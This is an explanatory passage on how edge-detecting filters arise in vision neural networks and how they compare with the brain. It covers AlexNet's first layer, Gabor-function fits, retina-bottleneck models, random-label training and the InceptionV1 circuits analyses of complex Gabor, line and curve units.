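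Pandey and colleagues also tested such filters in networks with one layer of fixed random filters, training only the final classifier. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, 100 structured filters had a 6% error rate, the same as 1,000 unstructured random ones, and 1,000 structured filters reduced the error to 2.5%. With only five training examples per digit, the lowest error was 27% for structured filters and 33% for unstructured ones. The benefit depended on the values of f and s, which they tuned on the digits instead of taking them from the mouse. When both were too small, 1,000 structured filters had an 8% error rate, compared with 6% for the same number of unstructured ones.

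The results support the idea that V1-like filters are useful partly because of their size and smoothness, at least in simple tasks. So far, the results haven't extended to harder tasks. Giving AlexNet's early layers structured starting weights produced no significant benefit on ImageNet, perhaps because the network had so much training data or because the change affected so few of its weights.

The model also does not explain how receptive fields arise in a developing brain, because Pandey and colleagues estimated f and s from recordings or tuned them to a task. They describe their approach as complementary to sparse coding and acknowledge that it captures only covariance, the same restriction that prevents PCA from finding edges. Clean Gabor filters and irregular patterns could have the same covariance across a population, so the close fit to mouse V1 cannot show which kind of filter the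 neurons have. The model also does not explain why sparse coding and ICA, starting from random weights, turn irregular patterns into oriented edge filters.

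## The first layer of trained image classifiers

Sparse coding and ICA learn edge filters by searching for sparse or independent descriptions of photographs. A classifier is trained to give each photograph the right label, which does not require sparse or independent responses. Yet the filters in its first layer often look much like those learned by sparse coding and ICA.

### AlexNet's filters

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described AlexNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colour channels. That gives 363 weights per filter and 34,848 in total, less than 0.1% of the network's roughly 60 million. The weights started as small random numbers. After training, the filters contained striped patterns with many different orientations and widths, along with blobs of colour.

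A filter's response to colour depends on how its three grids of weights compare. If the grids for red, green and blue are nearly identical, the filter responds to brightness alone. If the weights for red are positive and those for green are equally large but negative, the filter gives 0 on any grey patch and responds only where red and green differ.

AlexNet was too large for the memory of a single graphics processor, so its designers split each layer between two. Each processor held 48 of the first-layer filters, and units in the second layer took input only from first-layer units on the same processor. One processor ended up with mostly colourless striped filters and the other with mostly coloured ones. This happened in every training run, whatever the starting weights, although which processor held the coloured filters varied. Krizhevsky and colleagues attributed this separation to the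 restricted connections. The separation is weak evidence for a parallel with separate colour pathways in the brain, because it depends on a division that the designers made to save memory.

Similar filters appear in many other networks. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) noted that Gabor-like filters and colour blobs form in the first layer across different photograph collections and training objectives. They wrote that the pattern is so common that researchers who don't see it suspect a badly chosen setting or a software bug. If researchers therefore discard or retrain networks that lack the pattern, it could look more universal than it is.

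Not all first layers fit this pattern. Many later classifiers have first-layer filters of only 3 by 3 pixels, which are large enough for an edge filter like Sobel's but not for several stripes. InceptionV1's first layer is also less tidy than AlexNet's. In *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019) trained small classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories. They found no well-defined structure in the first layer of these networks, but oriented receptive fields appeared in the second.

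### Fitting Gabor functions to learned filters

Researchers can measure how closely learned filters resemble Gabor functions by finding the Gabor function that best matches each filter and correlating the two grids of numbers. This is more objective than judging from a page of small pictures, which makes it easy to overstate the resemblance. *Emergence of Lie Symmetries in Functional Architectures Learned by CNNs* (Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues, 2021) reports a mean correlation of 0.89 for a classifier trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 images.

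That mean covers 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, which receive each image only after the network has passed it through a single 11-by-11 filter. The mean therefore doesn't apply directly to an ordinary first layer like AlexNet's. It also excludes colour filters, because the photographs were greyscale.

For a single filter, a correlation of 0.89 means that the Gabor function accounts for about 79% of the variation among the weights. However, each fit adjusts eight numbers (strength, orientation, wavelength, phase, two coordinates for the centre and two widths for the envelope) to match only 49 weights. Such a flexible function would match even random weights to some extent. All the correlations were statistically significant, but a standard test only compares them with zero. Comparing them with the correlations for random filters would be a stricter test. Bertoni and colleagues also noted that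 some filters had more complex shapes that did not look like Gabor functions.

They then sorted the filters by phase into bar detectors and edge detectors, with dividing lines at 45 and 135 degrees. Both groups covered the range of orientations fairly evenly. Ringach's macaque cells formed separate bar-like and edge-like clusters. Sorting the learned filters this way cannot show whether they also form clusters, because it would assign every filter to one group or the other even if the phases were spread evenly.

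*LGN-CNN* (Bertoni, Citti and Sarti, 2019), an earlier study by three of the same researchers, compared a conventional classifier with one that had a single extra filter at the start. Both were trained on greyscale images from STL-10, which has 5,000 labelled training photographs in ten categories. The mean correlation with fitted Gabor functions was 0.72 for the conventional network and 0.94 for the network with the extra filter.

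These two figures are not directly comparable. The researchers fitted the conventional network's learned filters directly, but they first convolved each LGN-CNN filter with the initial one to approximate the combined effect of the two layers on an image. Convolution with a smooth filter reduces irregularities between neighbouring pixels, so it could raise the correlation even if the learned weights were no closer to Gabor functions. Smoothing the conventional filters in the same way would have made the comparison fairer. For an ordinary first layer, the more relevant figure is 0.72, which means that the Gabor fits account for about half the variation in the weights, although it comes from one small network.

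The LGN-CNN study also compared filter shapes with Ringach's macaque recordings, using his measures of envelope width and length. The conventional network's filters tended to extend across the stripes, so they had more stripes. Sparse coding and ICA filters differ from macaque cells in the same way. The LGN-CNN filters extended further along the stripes, as macaque receptive fields do. But this comparison relies on the slopes of lines drawn through scattered points, and it again uses unprocessed filters from one network and smoothed filters from the other.

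### A single filter before the first layer

LGN-CNN is named after the lateral geniculate nucleus in the thalamus. Its initial filter is 7 by 7 pixels, and training sets its weights together with those of the rest of the network. The filter developed a centre-surround shape, with a correlation of 0.95 with a Laplacian of Gaussian, a standard model of cells in the thalamus:

L(r) ∝ (1 − r²/2σ²) · exp(−r²/2σ²)

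Here r is the distance from the centre. The function is positive in the middle, becomes negative beyond r = 1.41σ and approaches zero further out. It is close in shape to a difference of Gaussians.

If a first layer has only one filter, that filter might become round because an oriented filter would miss some edges. For example, the Sobel filter for vertical edges outputs 0 for a horizontal edge, so if the later layers received only its output, none of them could recover horizontal edges. A round, centre-surround filter responds to edges of every orientation, and the next layer can then tell them apart.

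Bertoni and colleagues give a more formal argument. If rotating all the images doesn't change the training objective, and that objective has only one minimum, the best filter must be symmetrical, because otherwise a rotated copy would be a second minimum. Their proof covers a network with just one filter and a ReLU. The training objective of a full classifier usually has many minima, so the argument gives a reason to expect a symmetrical filter in LGN-CNN but doesn't prove that training will produce one.

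The training images could also have caused the symmetry, because the researchers had rotated each photograph by random angles. To check this, they also trained a network without the rotations, and measured symmetry by correlating each network's filter with an average of its own rotated copies. The correlation was 0.97 with the rotations and 0.94 without them. It also varied from 0.88 to 0.97 depending on how strongly training penalised large weights, and the filter they analysed came from the best setting. When they allowed two initial filters instead of one, the network learned an on-centre filter and an off-centre filter.

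In the 2021 network, Bertoni and colleagues found oriented filters but no round ones in the layer after the extra single-filter stage. When they removed that stage, round and oriented filters appeared together in the first layer. An ordinary classifier may therefore do in one layer what the visual system divides between the thalamus and V1.

They had also added learned connections between units in the V1-like layer, so that each unit's output became the average of its own response and a weighted sum of its neighbours' responses. In the example they plotted, a unit had excitatory connections with units of similar orientation at the same position and inhibitory connections with units whose orientations differed more. This can sharpen orientation tuning, much as competition between units does in sparse coding.

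The LGN-CNN study also tested the initial filter on Adelson's checker shadow illusion, in which two squares have the same grey value but the one in shadow looks lighter. The researchers applied the learned filter to the picture and then an approximate inverse, which restores local contrasts but not all the gradual changes in brightness. On a scale from −1 (black) to 1 (white), both squares started at −0.50. The square outside the shadow changed to −0.60 and the one inside to 0.23, so the square in shadow became the lighter one, as people perceive it. An exact Laplacian of Gaussian produced the same kind of change, so the effect comes from the centre-surround shape. The researchers added the inverse step, which is not part of the classifier.

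### A bottleneck modelled on the optic nerve

Lindsey and colleagues built the network that Celeghin and colleagues describe, with a restricted retinal output. They wanted to explain why centre-surround cells come before oriented ones. Earlier theories of efficient coding could explain both types only by assuming different constraints in the retina and V1, such as limits on the number of connections in the retina and on the rate of firing in V1. Lindsey and colleagues tested whether a single constraint, the limited number of fibres in the optic nerve, would produce both types.

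The network begins with two convolutional layers that represent the retina. Up to four more represent the brain's visual areas, followed by two fully connected layers that classify the image. Every convolutional layer has 32 units with 9-by-9 filters, except the retinal output, which has 1, 2, 4 or 32 units. For each design, the researchers trained ten networks on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. They mapped a unit's receptive field by calculating how a small change to each pixel of a blank image would alter the unit's response. This is mathematically equivalent to mapping a neuron's receptive field with faint random noise.

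When the retinal output had 32 units, most of its receptive fields were oriented. When it had 4, 2 or 1, they were centre-surround, and oriented fields appeared in the next layer. The exception was the design with no convolutional layers after the retina, where the shapes varied between training runs.

To measure how strongly oriented each field was, the researchers divided its strongest response to a bar at its preferred angle by its strongest response to a bar at right angles to that. A perfectly round field would score 1. Fields averaged 1.56 at the retinal output of the bottleneck networks and 3.05 in the next layer. Fields made of random noise scored 1.97, so the retinal fields were rounder than expected by chance.

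Even at its narrowest, the model's retinal "bottleneck" outputs as many values as the image contains, since a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels and one unit applied at every position produces 1,024 responses. The human retina compresses far more, from over 100 million light-sensitive cells to about a million nerve fibres. In the model, the narrow layer delays an expansion to 32,768 values until the next layer. Lindsey and colleagues also regard this expansion as the crucial factor. When they inserted a second narrow layer to represent the thalamus, both narrow layers developed centre-surround fields, and oriented fields appeared only where the number of units increased again.

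Having fewer units also means having fewer kinds of filter, which could have been the real cause of the centre-surround fields. To test this, the researchers let every position in the retinal layers learn its own weights, while still limiting the total number of responses. This version had too many weights to train from scratch, so they used it to replace the retinal layers of a trained 32-unit network and continued training. Centre-surround fields still formed, in on-centre and off-centre groups, so limiting the number of responses was enough to produce them without limiting the number of filter types.

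The connections between the two stages resemble those Hubel and Wiesel proposed in 1962. Oriented units took most of their input from centre-surround units at positions along the preferred edge. The weights were positive where the two units preferred the same polarity and negative where they preferred opposite ones. Nobody had programmed this arrangement into the network, so training can produce it. However, Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence that the brain's microcircuits match the model's.

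They also looked for simple and complex cells by mapping each unit several times, each time starting from a different random image. A linear unit gives the same map whatever the starting image. The maps varied more than twice as much in the second cortical layer as in the first, and the researchers compared the second layer to complex cells and the first to simple cells. But a changing map shows only that a unit is nonlinear, not that it has a complex cell's tolerance of position or polarity.

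Earlier work had produced centre-surround fields by adding noise to images and penalising activity, which offered a rival explanation to the bottleneck. Lindsey and colleagues tried both in a network without the bottleneck, but the fields stayed oriented at every setting that still allowed the network to classify images. Their model differs from the earlier one in many other ways, so this result doesn't refute the rival explanation for the retina.

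### Colour and network depth

Harris, Mihai and Hare (2019), in *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks*, repeated the bottleneck experiment with colour photographs. They counted a unit as colour-opponent if some hues raised its response above its level for a blank image and others lowered it below that level. In nearly all the networks with a single retinal output unit, that unit was colour-opponent. The most common opposition was between red and green, which is also one of the two main types in the monkey's thalamus.

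The researchers then randomly shuffled the red, green and blue channels of the training images. Colour opponency disappeared, while opposition between light and dark regions remained. Harris and colleagues concluded that opponent units come from the statistics of natural images. But shuffling destroys the usual relations between the colour channels and also makes hue useless for telling a frog from a truck. The experiment shows that colour-opponent units need consistent colours in the training images, but not whether they form because of the image statistics or because colour helps to predict the label.

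The number of later layers also affects what the early filters detect. As Lindsey and colleagues added cortical layers to their model, the retinal responses became more linear and preserved more information about the image, but separated the categories less well. They suggest that the same trade-off could explain why the most common ganglion cell in the mouse appears to detect predators overhead, whereas the most common type in primates is close to a linear filter. The model's inputs were all still images, however, and many specialised cells in real retinas respond to motion.

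Slapik (2025), in *Computational evidence for an inverse relationship between retinal and brain complexity*, tested the effect of depth without a bottleneck. The networks had six first-layer filters of 5 by 5 pixels and between two and five layers in total. For each filter, Slapik calculated

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

where m is the average response to the filter's preferred category and r is the average response to the other categories. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) A filter that responds equally to everything scores 0, and one that responds to a single category scores 1.

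First-layer filters in two-layer networks were more selective than those in four-layer and five-layer networks. The difference between two-layer and three-layer networks was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. One selective filter looked like a red square on a blue background and responded more to aeroplanes than to birds. A less selective filter, which looked like a green line over a pink one, responded about equally to both classes. Slapik scored each filter at the image position where it was most selective. The results suggest that later layers affect how specialised the first filters are. Slapik did not measure orientation tuning, so the results do not show whether depth makes the filters better edge detectors.

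### Training without labels, varied images or learned filters

Researchers have tried to separate the causes of early filters by removing parts of the usual training procedure. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) gave each training image a random label. A network can memorise such labels even though they contain no information about what the images show.

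The researchers proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the first-layer weights nevertheless take on a statistical property of the images. Let Σₓ be the covariance matrix of the image patches, which records how the brightness of each pair of pixels varies together, and let Σ_w be the corresponding matrix for the filter weights. If v is a principal component of the patches, then

Σₓ v = σ² v  and  Σ_w v = τ² v

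The filters therefore have the same principal components as the images, although the variances σ² and τ² can differ. Maennel and colleagues call this alignment. Their proof assumes that the inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero and that the starting weights favour no direction. Certain rotations of the pixel space leave the training rule and the distributions of images and starting weights unchanged, so by symmetry they must also leave the distribution of trained weights unchanged.

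Real photographs don't meet these assumptions, so the researchers also trained a network with 256 first-layer filters on CIFAR-10. The filters stayed much more closely aligned with the image patches than with a random set of directions, whether the labels were random or real. Maennel and colleagues explain the result for real labels by noting that a 3-by-3-pixel patch contains almost no information about the label.

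Alignment is a much weaker property than edge detection. In a patch of two neighbouring pixels with equal variance, the principal components are the sum and difference of the two brightnesses. Alignment requires the filters' weights on these two patterns to be uncorrelated across the set of filters, but any one filter can be any mixture of them. In a test with 70 networks trained on random labels, the principal components of the filters visibly resembled those of the image patches, but the resemblance was not obvious in individual filters.

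The random-label experiment therefore shows that first-layer filters can pick up structure from images without meaningful labels. It does not show that random labels produce filters like AlexNet's, because covariance, like PCA, does not capture the phase alignment that makes an edge.

Some of what a network learns from random labels is useful. In several experiments, a network trained first on random labels learned a second set of images faster, even after the researchers rescaled its weights to their original overall size. With other settings, training on random labels slowed later training because the deeper layers had become too specialised.

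Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2020), in *A critical analysis of self-supervision, or what we can learn from a single image*, trained networks without labels on one picture, which they cropped, rotated, rescaled and recoloured to make a large training set. In one version, the network was trained to predict how far each crop had been rotated. The researchers then tested how useful each layer's output was for classifying other photographs. The first few layers did as well as those of networks trained on millions of labelled images, but the deeper layers did worse.

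Good early filters therefore don't require a large and varied collection of photographs. They may still require natural structure, because a single detailed picture contains many edges, and rotating and rescaling it shows those edges at many angles and sizes. These changes also provide a training signal of their own, so Maennel and colleagues left them out of the random-label experiments.

A third type of experiment fixes the filters at random values and trains only what comes after them. In *What is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?*, Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2009) found that a two-stage network with random filters reached almost 63% accuracy on Caltech-101, a set of photographs in about a hundred categories. Learned filters raised this to just over 65%. Good accuracy on a task of that size is therefore no evidence that a network contains edge detectors.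 The experiment cannot explain why edge detectors form in other networks, because the random filters were never trained.

A network with frozen random filters may still contain edge detectors. *Rethinking 1x1 Convolutions* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2023) showed that some modern designs can match or exceed the results of ordinary training when their spatial filters stay random, provided that the network learns how to combine the filters' outputs. If no ReLU comes between the filtering and the combining, a weighted sum of the random filters' outputs equals the output of a single new filter, which can have the shape of an edge detector.

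## Position-tolerant edge detectors in InceptionV1

A first-layer edge filter responds only when an edge lies at a particular position in its receptive field and a particular side of the edge is dark. An object's outline can shift by a few pixels, and the object may be lighter or darker than its background, so a classifier also needs edge detectors that tolerate these changes. InceptionV1 has such detectors in its second layer, and researchers can read the weights that produce them.

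Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed studying a network one unit and one connection at a time, much as biologists began studying cells once they had microscopes. InceptionV1 has about 10,000 units. Distill, the online journal that published their work, described this as a large number, but one that a group could tackle together. The same group then surveyed all 1,056 units in the first five layers. They examined feature visualisations, dataset examples and each unit's connections to the layers before and after it, and grouped units that seemed to detect similar things into families.

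| Layer | Units | Some of the features found there |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Gabor filters, colour contrast |
| conv2d1 | 64 | Position-tolerant edges, colour contrast, coarse patterns |
| conv2d2 | 192 | Lines, corners, tiny curves, textures |
| mixed3a | 256 | Curves, small circles, triangles, absence of colour |
| mixed3b | 480 | Spirals, object boundaries, parted fur, crude heads |

The group sorted the units by hand partly because automatic labels can be misleading. One automatic method matches units to labelled objects in photographs. It associated a mixed3b unit most closely with cats, but the unit seems to detect whiskers that point to the left.

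### Filters of opposite sign

The conv2d0 filters cover 7 by 7 pixels in three colours. Most are Gabor filters or colour-contrast filters. The colour-contrast filters respond to one hue on one side and a roughly opposite hue on the other. The Gabor filters almost always come in pairs of opposite sign, so that one filter has positive weights where its partner has negative ones. Researchers saw the same pairing in other vision networks.

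These pairs are useful because ReLU removes each filter's negative responses, as in the Sobel example, but the partner responds positively to the same edges. Depending on the signs of its weights, the next layer can subtract one output from the other to recover the signed response from before ReLU, or add them to get the size of that response regardless of polarity.

Compared with the first layers of other networks, conv2d0 is untidy, and many of its filters are only rough versions of Gabor or colour-contrast filters. The group suspects that the training signal did not reach the early layers very well. Training adjusts each weight using an error signal passed backwards from the network's output, and this signal can become weak or distorted as it passes through many layers. InceptionV1 also came before batch normalisation and Adam were widely used to make deep networks easier to train. Batch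 normalisation keeps each unit's responses within a standard range during training, and Adam adapts the size of the changes separately for each weight.

The group acknowledged that they could not tell whether this explanation was right. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) provides some support. It shows the first layer of a later version of InceptionV1, from the TF-Slim software library, that uses batch normalisation and has cleaner filters. However, the two versions also differ in other ways, so batch normalisation may not be the reason. AlexNet used neither technique and still learned tidy filters, but it has only 8 layers, compared with InceptionV1's 22. If the group is right, depth probably contributed to the problem.

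### Adding filters of different phase

The second layer, conv2d1, is a 1-by-1 convolution. Each of its units has a single weight for each first-layer unit, so it can only combine the outputs of different filters at the same position. One family in this layer is the "complex Gabor" units, which the group named after complex cells. A complex Gabor unit has positive weights from several Gabor filters of similar orientation, including filters of opposite sign. It responds to an edge near its preferred orientation, whichever side is dark, and tolerates small shifts in the edge's position.

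An idealised example, which uses the same sum as Quaia and Krauzlis's model of V1, shows how addition produces this tolerance. (The numbers are an illustration, not weights from InceptionV1.) Take two Gabor filters that differ in phase by a quarter of a cycle, and add the negative of each, which makes four units. Let the angle p be the edge's position relative to the filters, with 360 degrees for one full wavelength. If the edge behaves like a striped pattern of strength 1, the first filter's response is cos p and the second's is sin p. After ReLU, the four outputs are the positive and negative parts of each. A conv2d1 unit that gives all four a weight of 1 computes

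max(0, cos p) + max(0, −cos p) + max(0, sin p) + max(0, −sin p) = |cos p| + |sin p|

| Phase p | Filter 1 | Its negative | Filter 2 | Its negative | Sum | Energy model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.37 | 1 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 210° | 0 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.37 | 1 |

Shifting the phase from 30 to 210 degrees swaps light and dark, so different units respond, but their sum stays at 1.37. Over a full cycle, each of the four units outputs zero half the time, while their sum varies only between 1 and 1.41 and the energy model's output stays at exactly 1.

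One opposite-sign pair would not be enough, because it gives |cos p|, which covers both polarities but falls to 0 at 90 degrees, where the second pair responds most strongly. Adding more phases makes the sum steadier. Four pairs spaced 45 degrees apart give a sum between 2.41 and 2.61, a variation of about 8%. A network can therefore come close to the energy model without squaring. A negative bias makes the sum less steady. Subtracting 0.5 from the two-pair sum leaves values between 0.5 and 0.91, so the largest response is 1.8 times the smallest. The real units probably vary more than these examples, because their filters are irregular and their weights unequal.

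Some of the position tolerance comes from the max pooling that InceptionV1 applies between the two layers, which keeps each conv2d0 filter's largest response in a 3-by-3 block of neighbouring positions. Because conv2d0 applies its filters at every second pixel, the positions in a block span four pixels, and the region that affects a unit grows from 7 to 11 pixels across.

Another step, local response normalisation, reduces a unit's output when certain other units respond strongly at the same position. This step is easy to leave out of a diagram of weights, but Gorton (2024) found in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* that small errors in it, introduced when programmers converted the network to different software, significantly changed the network's behaviour.

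The complex Gabor circuit also shows why researchers need to examine each layer in turn. A common shortcut for finding how a unit depends on inputs several layers back is to multiply the weights of successive layers together, ignoring ReLU. In the four-filter example, every pixel's contribution would be w − w + v − v = 0, where w and v are its weights in two of the filters. This would suggest that the unit's output does not depend on the image. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes the same cancellation in units that detect object boundaries by combining opposite cases. Hubel and Wiesel had a related problem when they mapped complex cells with spots of light.

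### Lines, corners and curves

Units in the third layer, conv2d2, have weights for a 3-by-3 block of conv2d1 positions, so they can respond to particular spatial arrangements of edges. With 64 inputs at each position, every unit has 576 weights. Neighbouring conv2d1 positions are four pixels apart in the image, so a conv2d2 unit takes input from a region 19 pixels across.

About 25% of the conv2d2 units are line detectors, which respond more strongly to a single long line than to the stripes of a Gabor pattern. The layer also contains detectors for corners, tiny curves and diverging lines, and one detector for a very small circle. Their feature visualisations show short Gabor-like segments arranged into the larger shape.

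A simplified horizontal line detector takes input from horizontal edge units at the left, centre and right of the block, each with a weight of 1, and has a bias of −1. A line that crosses the whole block gives 3 − 1 = 2, a line across two positions gives 1, and a short segment at one position gives 0. A small curve that touches the line's path at the centre might excite the middle input fully and the outer two by half, which gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 1. The group found that the real units also respond moderately to incomplete versions of their preferred shape. Replacing the two outer inputs with edge units tilted in opposite directions would turn the line detector into a curve detector.

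A circle detector applies the same principle around a centre point. Olah and colleagues describe a small-circle unit with positive weights from edges tangent to a circle around the centre, and a diverging-lines unit with positive weights from radial edges, which point outwards from the centre. Suppose a circle unit gives a weight of 1 to tangent edges at the eight positions around the centre and −1 to radial edges. A small circle then gives a total of 8, and a star of lines radiating from the centre gives −8, which ReLU turns into 0. A straight line across the top row gives only 1, because it is tangent at the top position but adds nothing at the two corners, where it runs midway between the tangent and radial directions.

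Line detectors also use colour. A horizontal line detector receives positive input from units that detect a change of colour across the line, whatever the hues, and negative input from units that detect a change of colour along it. A line between a red area and a green one therefore excites the detector more than the brightness edge alone would.

One way to check this account is to build a network from it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of an artificial network by hand to combine edges into lines and curves, and its curve units responded to test curves much as InceptionV1's do. Their result shows that these steps are enough to produce curve detectors, though the edge units in InceptionV1 may also have other functions.

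### How far the circuit matches complex cells

Hubel and Wiesel's scheme has the same basic outline as the circuit in InceptionV1. In both, units selective for orientation, position and polarity feed into units that keep the orientation preference, lose some of the other selectivity, and have larger receptive fields. Among the 119 cortical cells whose fields Hubel and Wiesel measured in 1962, complex fields were larger on average than simple ones.

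The two accounts differ in which inputs the complex cell combines. Hubel and Wiesel's diagram of an edge-preferring complex cell shows several simple cells with the same layout, light on the left and dark on the right, at staggered positions. The complex cell therefore tolerates a change of position but still prefers one polarity, as did the real cell on which they based the diagram. The closest match in InceptionV1 is max pooling, which combines copies of one filter at neighbouring positions. Complex Gabor units also combine filters of opposite polarity at the same position, which is closer to the energy model.

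Hubel and Wiesel did propose mixed inputs for a different cell, which fired when a horizontal slit of light was switched on in the lower half of its field or switched off in the upper half. They suggested that it received input from simple cells with excitatory centres in the lower half and from others with inhibitory centres in the upper half. These two types of input lay in different parts of the field, whereas the opposite-sign filters in InceptionV1 cover the same patch.

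This difference affects what we can conclude from the resemblance. InceptionV1's designers built in the pooling step, which guaranteed some tolerance of position, but conv2d1 learned to combine opposite-sign filters during training. Only some of the complex cells that Hubel and Wiesel recorded tolerated a change of polarity, so the learned part of the circuit resembles only those cells.

Complex cells and complex Gabor units may also differ in how much change in orientation they tolerate. Turning a slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees markedly reduced the response of one complex cell that Hubel and Wiesel described in detail. The group described complex Gabor units as tolerating some change in orientation, as one would expect of units that add filters with slightly different angles. Their evidence came mainly from weights and images, so the tuning widths of these units and of complex cells still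 need to be compared directly.

The circuit has no counterpart to much of what complex cells do. InceptionV1 processes one still image at a time, so its units cannot fire when a stimulus disappears or respond to movement in one direction. Many complex cells fired continuously while a slit moved across their fields, and Hubel and Wiesel thought this might help the animal perceive motion. Most cortical cells in their study (84%) responded to both eyes, whereas InceptionV1 has only one input image. V1's orientation columns have no counterpart either, because the order of units within conv2d1 has no spatial meaning.

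Hubel and Wiesel pointed out that excitation from an on-centre cell and inhibition from an off-centre cell at the same place would have similar effects on a cortical cell, and they could not tell which the brain used. In InceptionV1, the sign of each weight shows whether a connection is excitatory or inhibitory.

The step from simple to complex units also occurs deeper in the network. Olah and colleagues found separate detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, both with positive weights to a later unit that responds to dog heads facing either way. This fits Hubel and Wiesel's speculation that the step might be repeated, but it is no evidence that brains work the same way.

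### Rotated features and rotated weights

Many families in the survey consist of one feature at several orientations. Olah and colleagues call such a family equivariant, a term from the mathematics of symmetry. A function f is equivariant to a transformation g if

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

Transforming the input x has the same effect as transforming the output. Suppose four edge units prefer orientations of 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, and an edge at 0 degrees gives responses of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5. After the image turns by 45 degrees, the same four numbers shift by one place to become 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. Here g rotates the image on the left side of the equation and shifts the responses on the right side.

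Complex Gabor units repeat after a 180-degree rotation because they respond to both polarities, whereas first-layer edge filters repeat only after 360 degrees. Rotating the Sobel filter by 180 degrees reverses its sign. A filter for light bars still detects light bars after this rotation, so its opposite-sign partner, which detects dark bars, is not a rotated copy of it. Rotating a colour-contrast unit by 180 degrees swaps its two opposite hues.

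If rotated units detect the same feature, their incoming weights should be rotated copies too. Olah and colleagues write this as

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

where W(a → b) is the weight from unit a to unit b, and T rotates both units, including their relative positions. For example, the simplified horizontal line detector takes input from horizontal edge units at the left, centre and right. Turning everything by 90 degrees gives a vertical line detector with input from vertical edge units at the top, centre and bottom. Both the grid of weights and the orientation of the inputs have to turn. If only the grid turned, the new unit would detect a vertical stack of short horizontal edges.

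The circle detector has no orientation, so rotation leaves it unchanged. Its weights from vertical edges must therefore be a rotated copy of its weights from horizontal ones. The same rule applies to the diverging-lines unit, except that every edge is turned by 90 degrees relative to the circle detector's. A researcher who works out the connections for one orientation can predict the rest, leaving far fewer weights to interpret.

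The prediction is approximate. On a square grid, turning a pattern by 45 degrees moves the left and right inputs to the corners, which are 1.41 times as far from the centre. Olah and colleagues also found families with missing orientations and units with slightly different wiring. Treating every member of a family as an exact copy could hide these exceptions.

To test their understanding, Olah and colleagues trained a network loosely based on InceptionV1, designed so that half its units came in 16 rotated copies and the other half were invariant to rotation. They did not try to tune it, and it classified images very poorly, but it learned families of units resembling InceptionV1's detectors for curves, boundaries and parted fur. They regard this as a successful prediction. Since the design required rotated copies, the evidence lies in which features the network learned to detect in those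 copies, and it depends on researchers judging by eye that the features match InceptionV1's.

This experiment does not explain why ordinary training produces rotated copies. One explanation is that local patterns such as edges occur in photographs at many angles, and a network that detected them at only one angle would miss most of them. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) gives a more formal argument, proving that if a whole network is equivariant, some choice of weights gives the same function and makes each layer equivariant. The proof requires the weights to be identifiable, which means roughly that the network's behaviour determines them apart from trivial changes such as renumbering the units.

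The theorem probably applies better to mirror images than to rotations in InceptionV1. A photograph of a dog keeps its label when flipped left to right, but ordinary training doesn't require a classifier to recognise the dog upside down. This fits Olah and colleagues' observation that rotated copies become less prominent in the middle layers while mirror-image pairs become common. Rotated edge detectors in the early layers need a further explanation, such as the variety of angles in small image patches.

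Neurons in V1 may also share features across orientations. *A rotation-equivariant convolutional neural network model of primary visual cortex* describes a model that applies every learned feature at several orientations. The model predicted the responses of 6,000 neurons in mouse V1 better than an ordinary convolutional network with the same number of feature maps. Many neurons shared features that differed from standard Gabor filters. This result suggests that rotated copies of shared features describe these neurons efficiently, although the model includes these copies by design.

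### How reliable the unit families are

The group called its families "ad-hoc" and said that people had defined them for convenience in research. They suspected that some families were real divisions among features, but regarded others as convenient labels or had little confidence in them. Some units were the subject of whole articles, while the group examined many others for only a few minutes. The 25% figure for line detectors therefore depends on where the group drew the boundary between a line and an elongated Gabor pattern, and another group might get a different figure.

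In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk on this work, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's 10,000 units quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. These figures are the researchers' judgement of their own understanding, not the result of a test with fixed criteria. Distill presented the articles as early-stage exploratory research and invited critical comments from other specialists.

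Another difficulty is that researchers usually interpret the largest weights, but each unit also has many small weights that could have a substantial combined effect. Voss and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how much of a unit's behaviour the small weights account for. A diagram showing four strong connections to a complex Gabor unit may explain the unit's main response but miss conditions under which it behaves differently.

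Some units are also hard to classify because they are polysemantic. Olah and colleagues describe a later unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relationships. The problem already appears in the second layer, where the survey left unit 44 of conv2d1 uncategorised.

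Gorton returned to the same five layers with sparse autoencoders. Instead of treating each unit as a feature, this method writes a layer's activity x as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a learned combination of units and fᵢ(x) is its strength for a particular image patch. Training favours descriptions in which few of these strengths are above zero, as in sparse coding. For conv2d1, Gorton used four times as many combinations as units, or 256 for the layer's 64 units. Several of them drew on unit 44. Some responded to gradual changes of brightness at different orientations, and others to colour contrast or to edges in the manner of a complex Gabor unit.

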